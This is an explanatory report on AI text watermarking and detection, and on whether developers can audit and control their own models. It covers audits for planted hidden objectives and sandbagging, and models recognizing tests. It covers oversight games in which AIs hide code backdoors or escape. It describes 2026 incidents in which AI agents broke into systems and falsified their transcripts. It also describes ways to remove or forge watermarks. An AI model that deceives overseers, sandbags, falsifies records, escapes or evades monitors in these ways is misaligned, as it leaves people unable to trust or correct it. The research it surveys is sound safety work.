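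The EU's AI Act now requires providers to make sure that generated content is "marked in a machine-readable format", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research center at the University of Glasgow. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company and several other major developers have signed a code of practice on how to comply.

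Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between two suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". SynthID-Text replaces that number with one calculated from the key and the preceding words, without favoring any word. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows which digits to check can tell afterwards that they came from pi.

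The pattern can exist only where the model has a choice about what to write next. After "2 + 2 =" there is one sensible continuation, so arithmetic, factual statements and most computer code carry little of the pattern. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the opposite worry, that a press release written by a person could end up with the pattern because someone had used Claude to tidy it. Anthropic replied two days later that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the pattern to be detected, but that a translation does carry it because Claude chose all the wording. A positive result therefore means that Claude probably chose many of the words, but doesn't show who had the ideas. A negative result is even less informative, because the text could come from another company's model.

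According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, 19 Claude models now support the watermark, though on six older ones it may be unreliable when a customer changes certain settings. The detector is still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools can apply to use it, but ordinary readers cannot.

### Whether the detector has to stay secret

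Developers keep their detectors private mainly because they fear attackers would practice on them. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much that practice would help. They attacked four versions of two watermarks in texts of a few hundred words, trying in some attacks to remove the watermark and in others to forge it. A forged watermark would let someone blame a developer for text its model never wrote. The table shows the range of success rates when the attacker used a second AI model to rephrase the text.

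| What the attacker learns from the detector | Watermark removed | Watermark forged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is private | 70–95% | 0–0.4% |
| Only "watermarked" or "not watermarked" | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A score for every word | 99.5–100% | 6–79% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to prevent people from removing a watermark, since rephrasing the text usually works without any access to the detector. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues had similarly found that repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for one watermark from 99.3 to 9.7 percent, with 1 percent of human texts wrongly flagged, and only slightly reduced the quality of the writing. Secrecy helps more against forgery, which doesn't often succeed unless the detector reveals word-by-word scores.

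Milis and colleagues propose using two watermark keys and publishing one. Anyone could check a text with the public key. A forger who practices against it raises the public score but not the private one, and the developer, who has both keys, can see the mismatch. The check caught most straightforward forgeries. Forgers who knew about it and stopped before the mismatch became obvious still succeeded in up to 45 percent of cases, but they could see the public key's score for each word, and a developer could withhold those scores. A detector that answered only yes or no would let everyone recognize a model's writing while giving forgers almost no help, though the developer would still decide whether to add a watermark.

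A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can also store everything the model writes and search the archive for close matches. Outsiders have no such archive. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this method too, and repeated paraphrasing cut its accuracy from 100 percent to below 60 percent. Storing every user's conversations would also seriously threaten privacy.

### What access to the model still adds

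Without a watermark, a developer has to rely on the model's probabilities, as Grover's detector did. Two groups recently compared detectors that could use the model that wrote the text to detectors that had to use a substitute model. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, tested text that recent open-weight models wrote from instructions the detectors never saw. Guo and colleagues used mostly older models.

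| Study and method | AUROC with the model that wrote the text | AUROC with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Binoculars | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues: best method in each setting | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Guo and colleagues: Fast-DetectGPT | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Guo and colleagues: best method in each setting | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Binoculars shows why access to the model that wrote a text can matter so much. It compares how improbable the text is under one model with how much that model's predictions differ from a second model's. The comparison is very informative when one of the two models wrote the text, but with two small substitute models it was only slightly better than guessing.

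But an outsider can choose a method that suits having no access. The best such method in the test by Wang and colleagues was their own, which tracks how sharply a model's uncertainty about the next word rises and falls over a text. It needs only one small model, and it did worse when that model was the text's real author. Choosing the best method for each setting reduces the benefit of access to about 0.05 or 0.06. These gaps are approximate because both groups used somewhat different models or texts for the two settings. Access also didn't help with very short texts. On medical answers of about 30 words, no method scored much above 0.70 with or without access.

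### Detection by any strong model

In May 2026, people accused a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The author was cleared and went on to win the overall prize. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that Granta's method would have worked a few months later.

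Researchers gave leading models one text at a time, with no internet access and no samples for comparison, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The test used more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of the texts that AI had written entirely, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for the purpose, also identified 97 percent and flagged no human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind. Text that a person wrote and an AI then polished was harder to identify. On a smaller sample of such text, the leading closed models recognized the AI's part in 77 to 81 percent of cases.

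Models have become better at this task as their general ability has grown. On the smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both the prose and the ideas correctly for 27 percent of documents. GPT-5.2, from 2025, did so for 59 percent, and the best current models reach 91 percent. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reaches 63 percent. Price is not a major obstacle, since checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27.

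Claude Opus 5.5 also correctly named the company behind 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so it recognized two rival companies' writing about as well as its own developer's. Models did not seem to have a special ability to spot their own work. When Desai and colleagues compared stories by GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, both detectors rated Sol's stories as more likely to be AI-written.

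Recognizing AI prose therefore no longer depends on having built the model that wrote it. In 2019 the best detector of Grover's text was another copy of Grover. Now anyone who can pay for a leading model, or for Pangram, can detect text from most companies' models. The only advantage developers of strong models have is that they can use a new model before they sell it.

Identifying which developer's model wrote a text is harder outside the three biggest companies. No model named the right company for more than 35 percent of texts from the other eight developers tested. Most texts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were mistaken for Claude's, possibly because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's output. A watermark could identify the source in such cases, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one.

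### Text that escapes both kinds of detector

The prediction that better models would be harder to detect rests on Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption that models would write more and more like people. Developers do not train chatbots only to do that, so these detectors can succeed without contradicting the prediction. A *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, does come close to human writing, and Dhingra and Pruthi found that commercial detectors generally miss its output. Further training turns the base model into an assistant and gives it a recognizable style.

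Dhingra and Pruthi exploited this by having an agent, Claude Opus 5, build its answers largely from a base model's wording. Pangram's detection rate fell from 77 to 24 percent, while the answers stayed nearly as good on most tasks. The method cost up to 30 times as much per answer, which would deter many casual users but not a well-funded propaganda operation.

It would probably defeat the developer's watermark as well. Dhingra and Pruthi could not use Anthropic's detector, so they estimated detection rates for the favored-word scheme instead. With about 90 percent of the wording borrowed, the estimated rate was below 2 percent on three of their four sets of tasks and 40 percent on the other. Pangram could respond by training its detector on base models' writing, as Dhingra and Pruthi recommend. Anthropic has no similar remedy, because its key can leave a pattern only in words that Claude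 chose.

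## Can developers find and stop bad behavior in a model they trained?

A model's prose is easier to recognize than its aims. Training might give a model an aim nobody intended, and the model could then behave well whenever it detects a test. Its developer would have to find an aim that shows up in very little of what the model writes.

### What a developer holds over a model on its own servers

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer has a lot of power over it. It can search the training data for whatever might have taught the model a strange habit. It has the model's weights, usually including saved copies from earlier in training, so it can compare the model before and after a change. It can log everything the model reads, writes and does. It also chooses what the model sees, and can run the same test a thousand times with small variations. It decides which tools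 and accounts the model may use, and it can shut the model down. *AI control* is the attempt to use these powers to stay safe even if the model is untrustworthy.

The off switch is the easiest of these to use, but someone first has to notice a reason to use it. Much of the research has therefore focused on recognizing bad behavior.

### The search for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested how well people could find a model's hidden objective. One group trained a model to have such an objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it.

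*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model acquired its secret. The model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the fictional study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. It put chocolate in recipes, for example, to get high scores from reward models, even where their scoring was wrong.

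Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages and read the replies, much as a customer would. The successful teams searched the data and examined the model's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates the activity into features. They also tried techniques such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

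The experiment had only four teams, and all of them knew there was something to look for. Still, it suggests that a builder's access helps a lot in recognizing bad behavior. None of the teams had trained the model, so the advantage came from access and not from having built it, as with Grover's detector.

Later work suggested that the weights were less useful than they first seemed. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the fictional study. The autoencoder may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data.

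A developer can't rely on such a search, because the relevant documents may be very rare, and a model could also acquire a bad aim that no document describes. Searchers can also look in the wrong place. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game, agents with only the first stage of the training data did better than agents with all of it. The agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages, and searched there.

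### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a method that can find the objective without the training data. As a model processes each word, its internal activity forms a long list of numbers, h. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe this list in ordinary language. They train another copy to read only the description and rebuild the list, producing an estimate ĥ. Both copies learn to reduce the squared distance between the two lists:

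‖h − ĥ‖²

Nobody knows what the numbers really mean, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. The rebuilding step provides a score instead, because the list is harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out something important. After training, the rebuilt lists captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

Agents with this tool uncovered the planted objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without it they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internal activity. A developer could run the audit repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 13 percent chance, ten attempts would find the objective with probability

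1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Agents with the same habits will miss the same things, so real attempts are not independent. The developer would also have to sort through many wrong reports. That may be manageable, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents have more trouble thinking of the right hypothesis than checking it.

The descriptions can be false. When a model read about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. Researchers can catch a mistake like that by looking at the text, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several words and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of words about each word it examines.

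It has already exposed a weakness in staged tests. A developer can put its model in any situation it likes, but it can't be sure the model will believe the situation is real. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested in 26 percent of cases. The figure was 16 percent in a test of whether it would do something destructive, such as deleting important files, although the model never wrote that it suspected anything. In real conversations, the figure was under 1 percent.

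### Harder audits

Finding one planted objective doesn't show that the same tools will find others. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

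| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | No | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Replies that the model had to finish from a given opening | No | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | No | 53.2% |
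| Raw text that the model continued | No | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another AI wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without that help, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use the weights did worse than this, and sometimes made audits less successful. Pushing a model toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the investigator then wasted time on. On the models that were easiest to audit, weight-based tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but on models whose training had penalized confessions, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

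The three best techniques still work only if the investigator can feed the model text in any format, including half-written replies and messages with no assistant in them. This is something a developer can always do but a customer often can't. In this test, control over the model's inputs helped more than the ability to look inside it.

The results may understate how much access to the weights helps, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards and often misused good evidence. They may also overstate how well audits work in general, because the researchers planted each behavior with a short burst of extra training, which tends to leave clear traces. An aim that developed gradually throughout training could be harder to find.

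Auditors did worse still when they looked for *sandbagging*, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately failing tests of it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, mostly at AISI, gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

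Yet the ability to train the models proved very useful. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to identify the ones that were. But a developer can give every model the same brief training before a test and measure what each can do afterwards, without needing to know which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. They warn, however, that their models failed tests only because researchers had trained them to. The training might not work as well on a model that came to sandbag through its own reasoning.

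Training does not always remove what a developer wants to remove. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied open-weight models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. They examined individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a model, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. In other retrained models, comparing each neuron with its earlier version helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. A developer can make that comparison for any model it has trained, but outsiders need the weights from both before and after retraining.

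### Why Anthropic no longer puts a full explanation first

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain completely how a model works by breaking it into understandable parts and showing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety within 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult to get. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

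Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could solve directly. So two of the groups with the best access to advanced models concluded that they should stop waiting to fully understand them.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that models jumble unrelated concepts together. He says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what most neurons respond to falls far short of knowing what a model will do.

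Lindsey's other reason for the change is that an easier method, monitoring a model's written reasoning, may be getting less effective. Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have another program read it for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If they do, developers will depend more on white-box access, which they have not yet learned to use very well.

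### When the model is more capable than its overseer

People already need AI to help them read everything that their models produce, and the AI they trust most may be weaker than the one they want to check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed. They measured ability in *Elo* points, a rating system from chess. If the overseer's rating in some game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

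1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is one half. With a gap of 400 points it is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues rated each model's general ability separately from its skill at particular games. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then had models of varying ability play four games, both as the overseer and as the model trying to get past it, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability. The *Elo gap* in their main results is the difference in general ability between the two players.

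| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, which of them is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing AIs is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that an AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

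These estimates already assume that the overseers work in stages where that helps. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Three stages with an 80 percent chance each would succeed together only

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

of the time. A developer that repeats the exercise with each new generation of models faces the same arithmetic again. Even at 90 percent per generation, the chance of never having failed drops below half after seven.

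The overseer falls behind faster in some games than in others. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability improved the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponent more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked, though their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

The estimate for Backdoor Code also needs caution. In the games the researchers ran, even the strongest models did not get much past a 50 percent success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10 percent figure must come from extending the fitted lines to models stronger than any they tested. All the games used models from early 2025 that were following instructions to misbehave, and a model that describes its escape in a story does not have to carry it out.

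A developer could also search its model's training data, examine the model's internal activity and rerun it on the same problem, none of which these overseers could do with their opponents. The games measure how well a weaker AI does without these advantages, so they probably underestimate how well a developer that uses them would do, though in 2026 two leading developers did not use theirs in time.

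### How late developers noticed in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were running on a system that OpenAI could have shut down. OpenAI later reported that its current program for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that this program was not running at the time. OpenAI made its estimate after it knew what the agents had done, and hindsight makes any monitor look better. But even a much less effective monitor might have given staff a few hours' warning.

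The investigation relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, but the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR, one of the outside investigators, evaluated. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the main model's internal activity. The investigators could no longer question that model by the time they arrived, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

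Anthropic's case resulted partly from a mistake in the test setup. In late July, the company disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

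Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find the four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At that scale a monitor has to be extremely accurate. One that wrongly flagged a single harmless transcript in a thousand would produce

481,000,000 × 0.001 = 481,000

false alarms, far too many for people to read. At one in a million there would be 481, which a small team could get through in a few days.

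Anthropic now runs a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic could have built something like this before the tests, but it had believed the models were not connected to the internet.

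## Would a second AI built for the purpose beat the first?

Anthropic's new classifier is an AI that monitors other AIs, but only for a few kinds of misbehavior on the company's own computers. LeCun's second machine would have the much harder job of defeating a hostile superintelligence.

Three years before his debate with Russell, LeCun proposed a narrow AI whose only purpose would be to destroy a malevolent general one. He made the proposal in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because it could put all its resources into that job while its opponent also had to spend some on taking over the world. He put the passage between tags saying that he was not being really serious. By 2019 he had dropped the tags and gave a different reason, that specialized machines always beat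 general ones.

The plan works only if a specialist AI can beat a general one, the two have similar resources, the builders finish the specialist in time, and it does what they want.

Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the tags literally and answered only the rest of the post. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away, but said he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI. People worried about an AI that does damage while pursuing some other goal. This point also weakens LeCun's 2016 reasoning, although Muehlhauser didn't apply it there. If an AI normally uses a fifth of its computing power to protect itself, an attacker with equal computing power can devote five times as much to the fight. But an AI that isn't bent on conquest can drop its other projects when the attack begins, which removes the attacker's advantage.

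### Chess programs and programming contests

The best-known counterexample to LeCun's rule is AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, between his two statements of the rule. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After about four hours of training it had caught up with Stockfish, a chess program that experts had refined for years. In a 100-game match AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by examining more positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

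The match did not meet LeCun's condition of similar computing resources, because AlphaZero ran on Google's custom chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

Stockfish later recovered, but this took more than two years and an enormous number of test games played on volunteers' computers. Leela Chess Zero, a public project based on AlphaZero's method, beat it in the final of the main computer chess championship in 2019 and again in early 2020. That summer Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their hand-designed search, and the new version won about ten times as many pairs of games against the old one as it lost. Stockfish has won every season of the championship since mid-2020. So a specialist did win in the end, but only after its developers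 had borrowed from the more general approach.

Chatbots, which are general in a much stronger sense, have been poor at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) put the best model it tested, a version of OpenAI's o3, at an Elo rating of about 758. Stockfish is now at about 3,650. The two ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 2,892 points would give the weaker player an expected score of

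1 ÷ (1 + 10^(2892/400)) ≈ 1 in 17 million

Newer models may well play chess better, but *Game Arena* (2026) still used Stockfish to judge the moves when it had ten leading models from early 2026 play one another. However, anyone can download Stockfish, including an AI agent with access to a computer, and a specialist that both sides can use gives neither an advantage.

Programming contests offer a closer comparison, because the specialized and general systems are both language models. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three systems. The general model o1 had a rating of 1,673 on the contest site CodeForces. A specialized version of o1, with extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate solutions, reached 2,214. A newer general model, o3, reached 2,724 without the procedure. On problems from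 the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, the specialized system scored 213 points and o3 scored 396, each with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI noticed that o3 had learned part of the hand-designed procedure on its own. It would write a slow but simple program and use that program's answers to check a faster one.

OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, so this comparison doesn't meet LeCun's condition either. Specializing the same starting model helped a great deal, but not as much as moving to the next generation of general model.

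Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) give the best recent evidence for LeCun's position in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They trained two of Nvidia's general models on contest problems and tested them on the 2025 olympiad.

| Model | Total weights | Average score with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Small Nvidia model, general | 30 billion | 21.7% |
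| The same model, specialized | 30 billion | 48.5% |
| Large Nvidia model, general | 550 billion | 45.5% |
| The same model, specialized | 550 billion | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | – | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2, general | – | 66.0% |

The small specialist beat a general model 18 times its size. Another version of the large model, adapted to the olympiad and allowed 50 submissions per problem, scored 535 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498. The olympiad did not supervise that run, but the researchers carried it out before the problems became public.

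The specialists had learned from worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model that scored higher than either of them with one attempt. Specialization also improved the large model much less than the small one, partly because the large one received less extra training. Ficek and colleagues conclude that where size and cost don't matter much, lightly adapting a strong general model can work better than heavily training a weak one.

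So "always" is wrong, though specialization often helps a system of a given size. LeCun's word "specialized" is also ambiguous. A chess program has a narrow purpose and narrow abilities. A machine for neutralizing a superintelligence would have a narrow purpose, but it would need to understand hacking, persuasion, biology and anything else its opponent might use. The contest results suggest that the way to build such a machine is to start with the strongest general AI available and train it further.

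### Practice against an opponent that changes

Chess and programming contests have fixed rules and allow virtually unlimited practice. The adversary that beat KataGo also had unlimited practice, against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A developer might do something similar by training a second AI against a frozen copy of its own model, which most outsiders could not do. But the real opponent could keep learning after the copy was made, and a copy that recognized the exercise as a test might not behave as it would in a real conflict.

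LeCun's other proposal is an AI that sets the first one's objectives. Bengio objects that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. A small error in a judge does little harm if nobody is trying to exploit it, but it matters much more when a capable system searches for whatever the judge rates highest.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 plans that all have a true value of 0. Its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so a plan picked at random gets the right score on average. But the highest-scoring plan will typically score about 3.2, all of it error. If the system can search a million plans, the top score will typically be about 4.9. A stronger planner, which can search more plans, will therefore tend to choose one that the judge overrates by more.

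In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio gave the example of actor-critic learning, in which one program acts and another, the critic, estimates how well things will turn out. Researchers use the critic only to make training less noisy, and the acting program's goal is still the real reward. In a game, the real reward is known as soon as the game ends. LeCun's comparison, the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, can also keep learning because people can always show it more real photographs. An AI that judges a superintelligence's plans would have to learn from plans that turned out badly, and people may not survive many such plans.

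### Equal resources and copied strategies

LeCun's claim that the second AI would win assumes that it has resources similar to the first's. If a hostile AI had just appeared, people would probably have far more resources than it did, including nearly all the world's computers and factories. They might then not need to defeat it in a direct contest, because keeping their initial share of resources could be enough.

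Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out when people could match a hostile AI. The assumption is that whatever strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in tic-tac-toe can't have a guaranteed way to win. An extra mark never hurts, so if such a way existed, the first player could put a mark anywhere, then copy the second player's method and win as well, which is impossible because only one player can win.

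Suppose people hold 99 percent of the world's resources, a hostile AI holds 1 percent, and the people split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as it has, and people as a whole keep 99 percent. This strategy doesn't require a specialized machine. But if people and the AI started with equal resources, it would give people only half of the influence, which is much less than the certain win LeCun had in mind.

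Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in other arguments and discussed many ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not be able to build AIs that work for them. A hostile AI automatically serves its own aims, but people need AIs that are just as capable and also loyal. People may also care less than the AI about the distant future and spend their resources sooner, although Christiano thought they would lose influence this way only once and the loss would not compound. In the comments he added that some people may hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

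The AI researcher Wei Dai objected in the same comments that people may fail to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the AIs working for people would be as good at judging which resources matter, which again depends on having loyal ones. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the law also limits a defensive AI that obeys its owners, because they are liable for what it does. If a hostile AI steals computing power, a company's AI can't steal it back without permission.

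Disadvantages like these could make people's resources grow more slowly than the AI's. Suppose that the 99-to-1 lead is intact but that whenever the AI's resources double, people's resources grow by a factor of only 2^0.9, or about 1.87. After n doublings the two sides are equal if

99 × 2^(0.9n) = 2^n

n = log₂(99) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 66

People would lose their lead in 66 years if the AI doubled its resources every year, and in five and a half years if it doubled them every month.

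Sixty-six doublings, however, would give the AI about 70 billion billion times the resources it started with, and it would exhaust the planet long before that. Even if people's resources grew only half as fast as the AI's, the AI would need 13 doublings to draw level, and by then it alone would have about 98 times as much as the whole world had at the start. It would be faster for a hostile AI to seize or destroy what people have. People are vulnerable to that in a way that an AI may not be, because they need food, clean air and a livable climate.

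### Buterin's case for better armor

Vitalik Buterin's answer to that danger is to protect people, which doesn't require destroying the hostile AI. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) examines the ending of the AI 2027 scenario in which everybody dies. By mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 has quietly spread a biological weapon through the world's major cities, which it then triggers with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are now. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast that AI will have cured cancer and aging by 2029.

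For airborne diseases, Buterin estimates that better ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Immediate warnings to infected people could cut it by another factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. If these effects are independent,

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring that down to one at most, so an outbreak would stop growing. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and measles would still spread at 10. A weapon could also be more contagious than measles. The sensors that look for unfamiliar genetic material may matter more, since the attack in the scenario depends on going unnoticed.

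Buterin argues that the defenders' AI doesn't have to be the best in the world. He says that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings. In software, he thinks a superhuman bug finder that only attackers have would do great damage in the short run, but once everyone has one, developers can find the flaws before they release a program. He also wants everyone to have their own AI that warns them when another AI is trying to mislead them.

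Buterin describes this as arming the defenders by making "the world less vulnerable", which he prefers to hunting down every threat. The defenses don't have to work perfectly, because a powerful AI may not attack at all if there is a good chance that the attack will partly fail and reveal its intentions. He admits that the argument is speculative, that it is stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive, and that his measures against disease do not cover threats such as mosquito-sized drones. The argument also depends on local authorities keeping control of their own security, and on the leading AI being unable to hack every defense or persuade people not to build any.

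The plan conflicts with the usual hope that the builder will have a head start. If the developer's own AI is the danger, a long lead means nobody else has anything good enough to defend against it. Buterin therefore wants several groups to stay close to the frontier of AI capability.

### Whether the defenses would arrive in time

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect defenses to be enough. In their book's supplement, *We'd Lose* calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". They expect such an AI to find methods that people have not thought of, so blocking the attack in one scenario would prove little. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, also in the supplement, argues that learning to make AIs do what their operators intend would normally take a lot of trial and error, and that superintelligence leaves no room for error.

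When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators of AI 2027, reposted Buterin's essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Yudkowsky asked why defensive AI had not kept up already. Chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. The example shows that defenders can have the technology they need and still be late, though it doesn't show that such a defense is impossible. Buterin concedes that many of his measures are unlikely to be in place soon, but argues that the scenario's pace of progress would speed up the defenders too.

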